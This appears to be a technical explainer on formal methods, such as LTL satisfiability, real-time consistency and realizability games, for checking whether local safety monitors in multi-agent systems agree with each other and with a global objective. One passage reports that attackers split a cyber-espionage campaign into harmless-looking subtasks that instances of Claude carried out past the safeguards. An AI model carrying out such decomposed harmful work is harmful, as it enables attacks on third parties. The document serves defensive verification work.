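# Checking local safety monitors for consistency with each other and with a global objective

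## What local monitors and a global objective are, and four ways they can disagree

A multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that act in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse, control units in a car or software agents that run on language models. Engineers often give each agent a safety monitor, which is a program that watches the running system and reports any breach of that agent's rule. The group also has a global objective, such as moving every parcel without a collision, and usually no single agent's rule covers all of it. Engineers can use formal methods, the part of computer science that specifies and checks systems with mathematical logic, to determine whether the separate rules are consistent with one another and whether keeping all of them achieves the objective.

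Writing each rule carefully does not guarantee that the rules are consistent with each other or with the global objective. After several incidents in which groups of language-model agents carried out or attempted cyberattacks, Anderson concluded in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to the group.

### Traces, properties and monitors

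The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from the study of programs that run several processes at once. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties to be proved about such a program into safety properties, which require that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which require that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as concerning what a program may do and liveness as concerning what it must eventually do.

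Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact. They model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops they repeat its last state forever. Such a sequence is a trace. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. The two kinds then differ in what a finite part of a run can reveal:

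- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite run, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that lies in P.

"Two processes never use the printer at once" is a safety property, and "the program eventually stops" is a liveness property. Many properties are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each, so any objective stated over traces can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

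Properties are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), and four of its operators are enough for most of what follows. "Always p" means that p holds at every step, "next p" that it holds at the following step, and "eventually p" that it holds now or at some later step. "p weak until q" means that p holds at every step before q first does, or forever if q never holds. Weak until is a safety condition because it does not require q to happen.

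A monitor can check only the finite part of the trace that has occurred so far. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) defines three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the property, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. A monitor can therefore never report a liveness property as violated. Engineers who need an alarm add a deadline. For example, "the robot arrives within a hundred steps" is a safety property, because any failure is clear by the hundredth step.

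A shield is a monitor that also intervenes. Some remove dangerous actions before the agent chooses, and others replace a dangerous action after the agent chooses it.

A local property, or local rule, belongs to one agent. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each agent a fixed list of the facts its rules may mention. They evaluate a local rule on a trace of the whole system by ignoring every fact not on that agent's list. The global objective may refer to all the facts, and it may also include a reward. Adalat and colleagues, for example, look for the behaviour with the highest expected team reward among those that produce only safe traces.

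### Why each agent has its own monitor

A single monitor that checked the global objective directly would avoid the problem, but often nobody can build one. Different teams or suppliers make the parts of a system, and each writes rules for the part it knows. The parts also have different information. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) covers systems with no central observation point, where each monitor has a partial view and depends on messages from the others. Its analysis still assumes that no monitor sends false information, that every message eventually arrives, and that all components share one clock.

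Another reason to use local monitors is to reduce communication. Bauer and Falcone give the example of a car's seat-belt warning. A single formula requires that, at all times, either the speed is low or every occupied seat has its belt on. To check this centrally, every seat sensor would have to keep sending readings over a communication line shared with the car's critical functions, which cannot tolerate delay.

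Bauer and Falcone's method starts from the global formula. Local monitors pass the parts they cannot decide to one another, and if one reports a violation, the global formula has been violated. Rules written by separate teams are not derived from a shared global formula, so we can't infer anything about the global objective from a local verdict until someone proves how the two are connected.

### Two robots and a corridor

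Robot A waits at the west end of a corridor and robot B at the east end, and each has to reach the other side. The corridor is one lane wide, so the robots can pass each other only outside it. At each time step, a waiting robot chooses to stay or to enter, and both robots choose at the same moment. A robot that enters is inside at the next step and across at the step after that, and it crosses only once. A robot waits until it enters, and it may wait forever. For robot A, this is expressed in LTL as "A is waiting, weak until A is inside". Each robot's sensors show whether the other is currently waiting, inside or across, but not what it is about to do.

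The global objective has a safety part and a liveness part:

- always, A and B are not both inside;
- eventually A is across, and eventually B is across.

*Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) studies a version of this problem in which robots must get through a narrow corridor without central coordination or explicit communication. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys similar situations, such as doorways, hallways and blind corners, where typically two to four robots compete for a space that holds one.

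The following pair of local rules works. A's rule is that A eventually gets across. B's rule is that B stays out until A is across (a weak until), and that B eventually gets across once A has. A can enter at any step because B is out of the way, and B follows. The rules differ in order to break ties. Chandra and colleagues explain that two robots with the same role and information have several equally good solutions, and with nothing to break the tie they can deadlock or go back and forth between them.

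### Four ways the rules can fail

Now suppose both teams write the same rule: their robot must stay out until the other robot is across (a weak until), and must eventually get across itself. Each rule can be satisfied by itself; A's rule, for example, holds on a trace where B goes first. But no trace satisfies both rules. The first robot to enter would be inside before the other was across, and the same is true if both entered together. So neither robot may enter, yet both must get across. If one team deletes the requirement to stay out, the contradiction disappears. Deleting one robot's requirement to get across doesn't help, because the other robot must still get across and still may not enter.

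Running the monitors would not expose this. While both robots wait, A's rule could still be satisfied if B went, and B's could still be satisfied if A went, so both monitors report "undecided" for as long as the system runs. Alpern and Schneider's proofs contain an even clearer example with two properties: that from some point on the system stays in state a forever, and that from some point on it stays in state b forever. Every finite run can be continued to satisfy either property, but no trace satisfies both. Finding such a conflict requires examining the rules themselves, which software can do.

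In the second failure, the local rules are consistent with each other but make the global objective impossible. Suppose the teams leave arrival to the global objective and write only a courtesy rule for each robot: always, if the other robot is waiting, this robot is not inside at the next step. Both robots begin by waiting, so neither is inside at the next step and both are still waiting. The same argument applies at every later step. The only trace that satisfies both rules is therefore the one on which neither robot ever moves, and that trace violates the global objective.

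Real robots come close to this. Chandra and colleagues note that roboticists often find robots standing still to stay safe, which leads to deadlock. Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured the effect in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They placed two agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles and had each agent pick at random among its available moves. Without a shield, 73% of runs ended in a collision and 27% with both agents at their targets. A cautious shield, which often forced the agents to stay where they were, eliminated collisions but cut arrivals to about 5%. A more permissive shield also eliminated collisions, and 91% to 93% of runs reached the targets, provided the agents could observe nearby cells. The absolute figures mean little because agents that move at random navigate poorly. The gap between the two shields is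 more informative, since both were tested with the same random agents and both prevented all collisions.

Teams can check for both faults before anyone builds an agent. Whether the rules contradict one another or make the objective unattainable depends only on the rules, the objective and a few facts about the environment, for example that a robot waits until it enters.

A third pair of rules allows the robots to succeed but also allows them to crash. Each robot looks before it enters, so if the other robot is inside at any step, this robot is not inside at the next. At the start the corridor is empty, so both robots may enter, and at the next step they are inside together. One step later both are across. Both rules held throughout and the liveness part of the objective was met, but the robots collided. The rules are therefore not sufficient, meaning that they do not together imply the objective.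 Unlike in the earlier cases, timing matters here. If the robots took turns, each reading its sensors and moving before the other could act, the same rules would prevent the collision.

Lamport identified the underlying difficulty in 1977. Even if each process in a program is consistent on its own, the program as a whole may be inconsistent, because a statement that was true when one process reached a certain point can be made false by another process's next step. In the corridor, the statement "the way is clear" can become false in this way.

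The obvious repair can also rule out the best safe outcome. Adalat and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If a designer permits an action only when it is safe against everything the other agent might do, neither agent may choose 1. This removes the danger, but it also prevents the best safe outcome for the team, in which the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If 1 means "enter", the repair prevents the collision but leaves both agents at a standstill. *GameChat* (2025), which has robots settle priority by talking in natural language, starts from the same dilemma, in which two robots collide if they advance at the same speed and deadlock if they both hold back.

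Language-model agents have already caused harm that local checks failed to prevent. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, which other instances of Claude then carried out. The subtasks got past the safeguards, although the campaign as a whole was plainly harmful.

The remaining failure occurs when an agent cannot guarantee its own rule. Suppose B keeps its original rule, under which it stays out until A is across, and A has a stricter one, under which A is never inside together with B and eventually gets across. These rules are consistent, and together they secure the objective. However A chooses its moves, though, B could ignore its rule and do the same as A at every step, waiting when A waits and entering when A enters. If A ever enters, the two collide, and if A never enters, it never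 gets across. A's rule is therefore not realizable, meaning that A has no way of choosing its moves that keeps the rule whatever B does. If B misbehaves, A's monitor may report a violation that A could not have prevented. Because no agent can enforce global safety alone in many coordination problems, Adalat and colleagues let each agent rely on the others' obligations.

What an agent can keep also depends on what it can observe. Yang and Yoshida ran their permissive shield with three agents on a grid of the same size, again with nine obstacles. When the agents could observe only cells within a distance of one, the shield reached a point in 41% of runs where it could not offer an agent any set of moves that was sure to be safe. When they could observe cells within a distance of two, this happened in 2% of runs.

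## Joint satisfiability: whether all the properties can hold at once

Properties are jointly satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies all of them. In one of the corridor failures, no trace satisfied both robots' rules, and in another, no trace satisfied both the courtesy rules and the global objective. Most of the evidence on how well software finds such faults comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with writing down what a system must do. Engineers in that field call the check "consistency checking". Vuotto (2018), in *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, describes its aim as finding out whether any system can satisfy all the requirements at once.

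### From a list of formulas to a trace

Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, use the standard procedure for LTL:

1. Join all the formulas with "and" to make one long formula.
2. Translate the long formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite graph whose infinite paths stand for traces and in which some states count as accepting. The automaton accepts a trace if a path for that trace passes through an accepting state infinitely often.
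3. Search the graph for a cycle that contains an accepting state and that a path from the start leads to.
4. If there is such a cycle, follow the path to it and then go round it forever. The result is a witness, a trace that satisfies every formula. If there is no such cycle, no trace satisfies them all.

The translation splits each formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on. "Always p" becomes "p now, and always p from the next step". "Eventually p" becomes "p now, or eventually p from the next step". Each state of the automaton is a set of such obligations, and the translator discards any state that contains both a fact and its negation. This check misses paths that postpone "eventually p" at every step, because no single step contains a contradiction even though p never happens. The accepting states are defined to exclude such paths.

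The two courtesy rules from the corridor can hold together. "A yields" means that whenever B is waiting, A is not inside at the next step, and "B yields" is the same rule with the robots swapped. The long formula also needs the facts of the corridor, for example that both robots begin by waiting and that each waits until it is inside. Since the two rules keep both robots waiting, the obligations are the same at every step and the graph is a single loop. No requirement that something eventually happen is left unmet on the loop, so the automaton accepts it, and the checker returns the witness in which both robots wait forever.

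The next step adds part of the global objective, "eventually A is across", to the conjunction. The loop is still there, but A never gets across in it, so the automaton no longer accepts it. There is no other path, which proves that the courtesy rules make the objective unattainable. The same test works for any set of local rules. If the rules are satisfiable by themselves but not together with the global objective, they make it unattainable.

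A positive answer is much weaker, because it shows only that the group succeeds on at least one trace that satisfies the rules. Other such traces may end in a collision. The check also assumes that a single planner makes every choice, so it cannot show that an agent can keep its rule whatever the others do.

Engineers should read the witness as well as the verdict. If they left out the fact that a robot waits until it is inside the corridor, the checker would find the courtesy rules compatible with the objective. Its witness could have both robots waiting at one step and across at the next, without ever having been in the corridor. Inconsistent names can also hide conflicts when separate teams write the rules. If one team writes "arm_idle" and another "armidle", a checker treats them as unrelated facts and misses any conflict between rules that depends on their being the same. Vuotto looks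 for such errors by linking requirements that share a variable and reporting the smallest group that has no link to the rest.

For LTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but no known method is fast in every case. The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with that length, and each added rule makes the formula longer.

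### Finding the rules that clash

Suppose the team behind robot A dislikes the standstill and adds a deadline, under which A must be inside the corridor within three steps. There are now three rules, and any two of them can hold:

- With "A yields" and "B yields", both robots wait forever.
- With "A yields" and the deadline, B enters at once and A enters one step later, when B is no longer waiting.
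- With "B yields" and the deadline, A enters at once while B waits.

The three rules cannot all hold at once, because the two courtesy rules together keep A waiting past its deadline. A team that compared the rules only two at a time would miss this conflict.

These three rules form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that they cannot all hold at once, but the rest can if any one is removed. Engineers can repair the conflict by dropping or relaxing any one of the three, but not by changing other rules. Many tools report an "unsatisfiable core", a set of rules that cannot all hold but may not be minimal.

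Vuotto implemented a simple way to find a minimal set of conflicting rules. The program removes each rule from an inconsistent list in turn and checks whether the remaining rules can all hold together. If they can, the removed rule is part of the conflict and the program puts it back. Otherwise the program discards it. Suppose the corridor list also contained a rule that B's lamp is on whenever B is inside. The other three rules still conflict without it, so the program discards it. Removing any of those three ends the conflict, so the program keeps them. A list of n rules takes n checks, which Vuotto considers inefficient, and the program finds only one conflict even if there are several.

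Barnat and colleagues search for every minimal inconsistent set of rules. Ten rules have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but most don't need a separate check, because any set that contains an inconsistent set is also inconsistent, and any subset of a consistent set is also consistent. The program starts with the single rules and the complete list and works towards the medium-sized sets.

The example has four rules for a cabin heater, and the program finds three faults. One rule contradicts itself. A second rule requires that requests for heat keep coming and that the heater eventually respond to each. It conflicts with a third rule, which says that fuel is finite and so heating eventually stops for good, and with a fourth, which says that an override command eventually arrives, after which nobody requests heat.

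The heater's conflict comes partly from the translation into logic. In English, a request "may always be issued". LTL describes one trace at a time and cannot express "may", so the formula requires that requests never stop. If it required only a response to each request, the finite fuel would cause no contradiction, because the requests could stop first. A reported conflict can therefore point to a badly translated rule. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses compact language models to translate English requirements into LTL, and the witness or core from a satisfiability checker can serve as feedback on the translation.

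### Speeds, durations and mistakes in the checkers

Rules for machines often mention numbers. *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* (Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues, 2017) reduces such rules to ordinary LTL. If the rules compare a speed only with 10 and 15.5, the checker has to distinguish only five cases: below 10, exactly 10, between 10 and 15.5, exactly 15.5, and above 15.5. Each case becomes a fact that is true or false, and extra formulas ensure that no two are true at once.

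Signal temporal logic (STL) handles both numbers and time limits directly. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, give the example of an irrigation controller with three requirements:

- From every moment up to time 100, the water flow must reach at least 50 litres a minute at some point between 10 and 40 time units ahead.
- Whenever the flow reaches 50, it must fall below 5 within 10 time units and stay there for another 30.
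- The flow must always be below 100.

Their tool, also called STLSAT, takes less than a second to find that the set is inconsistent and to single out the two watering requirements. These conflict because the window in which water must flow and the dry period are both 31 steps long, counting both ends, so one of the windows falls entirely within a dry period. If the dry period were one step shorter, a pump that ran for one step in every 31 would meet all three requirements.

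Time limits make the problem harder in the worst case. With bounded intervals and discrete time steps, STL satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A deadline of a million steps takes only seven digits to write, but a checker that works step by step must process a million steps.

Checkers therefore take shortcuts, which can be wrong. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, presented a method that jumps over stretches of time in which no new constraint appears, along with proofs that it was correct. Zamponi and colleagues, who include Bartocci and Chiari, later found that a jump could move an obligation past the moment when it conflicted with another, so the tool could declare contradictory formulas consistent. They replaced the jump rule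 and formalized the new correctness proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

In the example given, the old tool accepted the contradictory formula together with a witness that did not satisfy it. Testing a witness against the formulas is much easier than finding one, so engineers can catch this kind of error by testing each witness. A verdict of "inconsistent" comes with no witness to test, though engineers can examine a small core by hand.

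Checking reported conflicts by hand is also useful. Barnat and colleagues describe two conflicts in an invented set of rules for landing an aeroplane, but the printed formulas don't match their account. One rule requires the plane to have its undercarriage down at some point while flying faster than 200 mph. It contradicts a rule that keeps the undercarriage up above that speed, but the paper names a different rule as the conflicting one. The paper lists three rules for the other conflict, although two of them are enough to produce it.

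### How large a set software can check

The main case studies differ widely in size and solving time. STLSAT has three solving methods, and the table gives the time of the fastest.

| Study | Requirements | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnat and colleagues | 3, avionics | consistent | 0.1 s |
| Barnat and colleagues | 5, avionics | consistent | 0.1 s |
| Barnat and colleagues | 10, demonstration lift | consistent | 74 s |
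| Barnat and colleagues | 10, avionics | consistent | 59 hours |
| Narizzano and colleagues | 75, robot arm | consistent | 37 s |
| Zamponi and colleagues | 31, aerospace | consistent | 38 s |
| Zamponi and colleagues | 37, cyber-physical system | inconsistent | 0.02 s |

The number of requirements poorly predicts how long a check takes. The ten avionics requirements that took 59 hours came from the aerospace company Honeywell, and Barnat and colleagues attribute the time to complicated formulas, some with precise timing. The robot-arm requirements, by contrast, follow a few sentence templates, such as "it is always the case that if P holds, then Q holds as well". The time also depends on the method. One of STLSAT's methods settled the 37 requirements almost instantly, while the other two ran out of time at 120 seconds. On the 31 aerospace requirements, that method ran out of time and another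 succeeded. Zamponi and colleagues therefore run all three in parallel. They also tested 63 formulas from real avionics systems, all of them satisfiable. STLSAT solved 62 within 80 seconds each and could not read the remaining one, whereas an older checker solved 46.

Much larger sets are feasible when the requirements are simple. Narizzano and colleagues generated requirements at random from their templates and report checking sets of 1,920, with 160 variables, in under 500 seconds. In their hardest setting, with 640 variables, the checker solved more than 60% of the problems within ten minutes. Random requirements may not interact the way rules for a single machine do, so the 75 requirements for the robot arm are better evidence of how checking performs in practice.

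The case studies give less evidence on whether the check finds faults that engineers have missed. The Honeywell sets contained no contradictions, only two requirements that followed from others. For the robot arm, Narizzano and colleagues planted six faults, one at a time, and the checker detected each in 2 to 50 seconds. Honeywell's engineers did report that, after the first week, writing a requirement in LTL with a tool's help added less than five minutes, and that the average time for the corresponding stages of the work fell by 18%.

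### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

A rule of the form "whenever P happens, Q must follow" holds on every trace where P never happens, and is then said to hold vacuously. In an example from Barnat and colleagues, one rule says that if a signal is on, it must be on at the next step, and another says that if the signal is on, it must be off at the next step. The two rules are jointly satisfiable because both hold if the signal never comes on. This result is correct but of little use to an engineer who intends to use the signal.

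To fix this, the engineer takes each rule in turn, adds "eventually P" to the whole list, where P is the rule's trigger, and runs the check again. For the pair above, the enlarged list is unsatisfiable, which exposes the problem. Each trigger needs its own check because two rules, such as one about emergencies and one about normal shutdown, can both be useful even if no single run includes both events. Barnat and colleagues proved that no minimal conflict needs two such requirements at once, provided that each is possible by itself, so the number of extra checks grows with the number of triggers, not the number of their combinations.

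One of the faults planted in the robot-arm rules shows how easily a contradiction can stay hidden. An existing rule was that the arm is idle in its initial state, and the planted rule was that it is not. The plain check caught this contradiction only because other rules require the robot to start in that state.

The other planted fault set a minimum speed of 15.5 degrees per second for a joint whenever the arm moves. An existing rule set a maximum of 10 when an object is within 20 centimetres. The two rules are compatible as long as nothing comes that close to the moving arm. The checker reported a contradiction because the fault also required the arm to move, at some point, with an object 10 centimetres away. Without that requirement, the set would have passed the check, and the contradiction would have appeared only when something got close to the moving arm.

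The courtesy rules in the corridor would pass a vacuity test because their trigger, that the other robot is waiting, is true from the first step. But the rules prevent movement, so the engineer has to add the global objective to see the fault.

### Conflicts that appear only after certain events

Rules can also be compatible on some traces but make a violation inevitable on others before any rule has been broken. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system with two rules. It must respond to any request after three or four time steps. If it receives a repair signal, it must be silent for three steps, starting five steps after the signal. A trace without repairs can satisfy both rules. But if the repair signal arrives at step 0 and a request at step 3, the response is due at step 6 or 7, and the system has to be silent at steps 5, 6 and 7. A violation is therefore already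 inevitable at step 3, but separate monitors would both report "undecided" because neither rule has been broken and each could still be kept by itself.

Real-time consistency, which Post and colleagues proposed in 2011, rules out such traps. A set of requirements is real-time consistent if every finite trace that has violated none of them can be extended to an infinite trace that violates none of them. For monitors, this means that if a joint violation is inevitable, at least one monitor must already have reported a violation.

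Adding a rule cannot make an unsatisfiable set satisfiable, but it can make a set real-time consistent. In the repair example, Jéron and colleagues add a rule that no request arrives during maintenance. The trace that led into the trap now breaks this rule as soon as the request arrives, and the enlarged set is real-time consistent. The system may not be able to enforce such a rule, particularly if the requests come from people outside it.

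The full check takes a lot of computation because it combines the automata for all the rules, which multiplies the number of states. Jéron and colleagues therefore begin with two rules. Their program searches for a trace that has violated neither rule but will violate at least one however it continues. It then tests this trace against the remaining rules. If the trace violates none of them, it is a trap for the whole set. If it violates one, the program adds that rule to the pair and searches again.

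In the corridor, this method finds the conflict from only two rules, "A yields" and A's deadline. Suppose both robots are still waiting after two steps. The deadline requires A to be inside at the next step, but "A yields" forbids it. No rule has been violated yet, including "B yields", so the trace is a trap for all three rules. Checking the same pair for joint satisfiability found no conflict, because a trace on which B goes first satisfies both rules.

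Checking pairs of rules for partial consistency takes less computation. The check considers only moments when either rule could be violated at the next step. If one trace reaches such a moment within a given number of steps and then keeps the first rule, and another does the same for the second rule, partial consistency requires a trace that reaches such a moment within the same number of steps and keeps both. A pair that fails this check is not real-time consistent, though one that passes could still contain a trap.

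Jéron and colleagues tried both checks on a factory system in which a carriage and a pushing arm move objects onto a conveyor belt. They used six sets of 15 to 29 requirements. In the smallest set, the search for real-time inconsistencies found five conflicts in 24 seconds, and the partial check found four in 36 seconds. In one set of 18, the real-time search found a conflict that the partial check missed. Neither method found a conflict in the other four sets. For the largest of these, the real-time search took 5,311 seconds and the partial check took 138. A third method, which looks for immediate real-time conflicts within a limited number of steps, found as many conflicts as the real-time search in all six sets and took 232 seconds on the largest. The experiments searched only small groups of requirements, so finding no conflicts does not prove that a set is consistent.

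### Goals that fail together in particular circumstances

A trap is a single sequence of events, and an engineer may prefer a general description of when the rules clash. A boundary condition provides one. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, define it for a set of goals and a set of facts about the environment. A formula is a boundary condition if it meets three requirements:

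- No trace satisfies the formula, the facts and all the goals together.
- After the removal of any one goal, some trace satisfies the rest.
- The formula is not simply equivalent to "at least one goal fails".

Their main example is the controller of a water pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step, and if there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step. The goals are compatible while at most one danger is present. "The water is high and there is methane" is a boundary condition, and it is exactly the case the engineers have not provided for. In the corridor, "B is waiting at the start and for the next two steps" is a boundary condition for A's courtesy rule and A's deadline.

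Boundary conditions also cover conflicts that real-time consistency misses. Xia and colleagues describe a lift with two goals: after every call the doors eventually open, and the doors open only if the lift was at the floor one step earlier. These goals clash if someone keeps calling and the lift never reaches the floor. The goals are still real-time consistent, because after any finite trace the lift could still arrive. The boundary condition points to a missing goal that the lift eventually reaches the floor after a call.

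An earlier method for finding boundary conditions used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate formulas. It took between 44 and 4,150 seconds per set on 15 published sets of requirements. Xia and colleagues' method takes at most 3.6 seconds. It starts from "at least one goal fails" and narrows one of the alternatives just enough for the result to meet the definition. For the mine pump, one such result is "the water is high and the pump is off at the next step, or at some point there is methane and the pump is on at the next step". This describes two ways of breaking a goal, but it doesn't show that high water and methane together are the problem.

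Their other method produces more useful answers. It looks for a trace that violates only one goal and a trace that violates only the other, where the two differ in a single fact at a single step, such as whether the pump is on. It then drops that fact and combines the rest to get the circumstance in which the goals clash. The method found readable conditions like this in 11 of the 15 sets, taking between a few thousandths of a second and 37 seconds.

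The genetic method also returned boundary conditions for two sets that had none, because the satisfiability checker it used had a bug. In both sets, one goal already followed from the other goals and the facts. A formula that contradicts the full set still contradicts what is left when that goal is removed, so no formula can meet the definition of a boundary condition. Xia and colleagues test for redundant goals before they begin the search.

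## Realizability: whether agents can keep the properties whatever else happens

Unlike a satisfiability check, a realizability check accounts for which agent controls what. A property is realizable for an agent if the agent has a strategy that guarantees the property holds no matter what the other agents and the rest of the environment do. A strategy chooses each action based on what the agent has observed so far.

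Suppose robot A has the rule that, at the first step, it enters the corridor exactly when robot B does not. The rule is satisfiable, because it holds whenever exactly one robot enters. But both robots choose at the same moment, so whatever A does, B may do the same and break the rule. The rule is not realizable, because A has no choice that guarantees it.

The order of the choices matters. If A could see B's choice before making its own, it could just do the opposite. Otherwise, A needs a single action that works for every choice B might make. *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2014) gives a more extreme example, in which the output must always equal the input three steps later. Some traces satisfy this requirement, but a system could guarantee it only by predicting its input three steps ahead.

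If every agent can guarantee its own rule whatever the others do, the rules are jointly satisfiable, because the trace produced when all the agents follow their strategies satisfies every rule. This argument fails if each check lets the agent being checked see the others' choices before making its own. Suppose robot A must enter exactly when robot B does not, and B must enter exactly when A does. Each robot could keep its rule if it chose second, so both rules would pass their checks, but no trace satisfies both.

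### A safety game solved by hand

For a safety property, a program can decide realizability by treating the agent and its environment as players in a game, which the agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. With finitely many states, the method is:

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. Remove every state from which each of the agent's actions might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller set until nothing changes.

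The agent can stay safe forever from exactly the states that remain, by always choosing an action guaranteed to keep it in one of those states. The property is realizable if the starting state is one of them.

Let A be the agent and let B enter whenever it likes. A must never be inside together with B, and A must be inside within three steps. A state records where each robot is and, while A is waiting, how many steps A has left. Eleven safe states can occur, and the method removes three of them:

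| Round | State removed | Why no action of A is sure to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both waiting, one step left | staying misses the deadline, and entering may cause a collision |
| 2 | both waiting, two steps left | staying may lead to "both waiting, one step left", and entering may cause a collision |
| 3 | both waiting, three steps left | staying may lead to "both waiting, two steps left", and entering may cause a collision |
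| 4 | none | |

The game starts with both robots waiting and three steps left, so A cannot guarantee that it will keep its rules. But B cannot force A to fail either, because whatever B does at the first step, A may happen to do the opposite, and from then on A can keep its rules.

Without the deadline, the method removes nothing, because A can stay whenever both robots are waiting. A then keeps its safety rule by never moving, as under the courtesy rules.

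With the deadline, the rules become realizable if A can see B's choice before making its own. The method still removes "both waiting, one step left", since B might enter at the last moment and force A to either collide or miss the deadline. But with two or three steps left, A can enter if B stays and wait if B enters, so the method keeps the starting state.

The result of the game can also serve as a shield, which blocks any action that might lead out of the surviving set.

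Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, express the same idea as an equation. They describe a component by an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its behaviour. In their definition, a state s is viable when:

viable(s) = for every input a that the assumption permits in s, there is a next state s′ such that the guarantee permits the step from s to s′ on input a, and viable(s′).

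The equation defines "viable" in terms of itself. Its intended solution is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states that satisfies it. If there are finitely many states, we can compute this set by starting with all of them and repeatedly removing those that fail the equation's condition. The guarantee is realizable if at least one permitted initial state is viable.

In this equation, the input comes before the response, so a component can react to an input within the same step. An engineer using it for the corridor would have to delay A's view of B's choice by one step. Otherwise the check would wrongly pass the rule that A enters exactly when B does not.

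### What the check costs

A program can solve a safety game in time proportional to the number of possible moves if the states are listed one by one. But the number of states can double with every true-or-false fact the rules mention.

Liveness properties need a more elaborate game, because the agent must also make progress. Checking realizability for full LTL is in the class 2EXPTIME. As Mavridou and colleagues recount, Pnueli and Rosner showed that the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, as in 2^(2^n). Checking satisfiability requires only polynomial memory. A satisfiability checker has to find just one continuation that works, whereas an agent must commit to an action before it knows which continuation will occur.

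Many tools therefore accept only part of LTL. A common choice is General Reactivity of Rank 1, or GR(1), which allows step-by-step safety rules and requirements of the form "if the environment keeps doing these things again and again, the system must keep doing those things again and again". An algorithm exists for GR(1) that runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the number of facts. The restriction also limits what engineers can write. Yan and colleagues note that an earlier GR(1) tool for robots excluded "until" and allowed at most one "next".

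Rules about unbounded numbers are harder still to check. If a state can contain any integer or real number, the process of removing states may never finish. Realizability is then undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give a correct answer in every case.

### Tests on real requirements

Yan and colleagues built SpecCC, a tool that translates structured English into LTL and then tries to construct a controller that satisfies all the formulas. They applied it to 22 specifications with 6 to 56 formulas each, for a medical infusion pump, a set of online services and rescue robots. Each check took between 1 and 34 seconds. One specification, with 25 formulas, required two robots to look for injured people in five rooms without ever being in the same room. Checking it took 7 seconds. The tool looks for a single controller that commands both robots, so the result does not show that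 two robots with separate information could manage the task.

SpecCC initially failed to build a controller for two of the online services. In both cases it had misclassified inputs or outputs, and the specifications passed once the researchers corrected this. The tool guesses the classification from grammar, treating whatever follows "if" as an input and the response as an output, and then prompts the user for help. A realizability check can give the wrong answer without this distinction, which a satisfiability check does not need.

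The published formulas for the infusion pump show that a "realizable" verdict can also mislead. One requirement is that the pump switch to manual mode if no valid blood pressure is available for 180 seconds. After the tool shortened the time scale, the formula required the switch three steps before the pressure reading was missing. A controller cannot foresee a missing reading, but it can satisfy the formula by calling for manual mode all the time. The formulas also treat "trigger manual mode" and "start manual mode" as unrelated facts, the same naming fault as with "arm_idle" and "armidle".

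NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) also accepts structured English. Mavridou and colleagues use a liquid mixer with 12 requirements as an example. When someone presses the start button and the liquid is low, the controller must open a valve immediately. When someone presses the emergency button, it must close the same valve immediately. The two requirements are jointly satisfiable because both can hold if nobody presses both buttons at once. They are not realizable, because the controller can't prevent someone from pressing both when the liquid is low.

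To save time, FRET splits the requirements into groups that share no outputs and checks each group separately. Mavridou and colleagues proved that the whole set is realizable exactly when every group is, provided that all groups rely on the same assumption and that it concerns only the inputs. Groups that share an output could each pass and still conflict. If two teams write local monitor rules for the same valve or motor, checking each team's rules alone could therefore miss a conflict.

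The table shows how much splitting long requirements into short ones helped with one of the two algorithms tested. The last two rows are for the split versions.

| System | Requirements | Groups | Realizable? | Time for the whole set | Time by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid mixer | 12 | 6 | no | 10 s | 6 s |
| Control-loop regulators | 10 | 5 | yes | 100 s | 6 s |
| Autopilot modes | 13 | 3 | no | 1,525 s | 7 s |
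| Flight control computer | 79 | 38 | yes | over 12 hours | 16 s |
| Aircraft output signals | 190 | 21 | no | over 12 hours | 641 s |

Better solvers help too, and the developers later cut the check of the whole autopilot set to 0.6 seconds. But neither algorithm reached a definite verdict on three of the twelve benchmarks in the 2021 study, even after splitting where possible. Nonlinear arithmetic was a major cause. The algorithms also don't support liveness properties.

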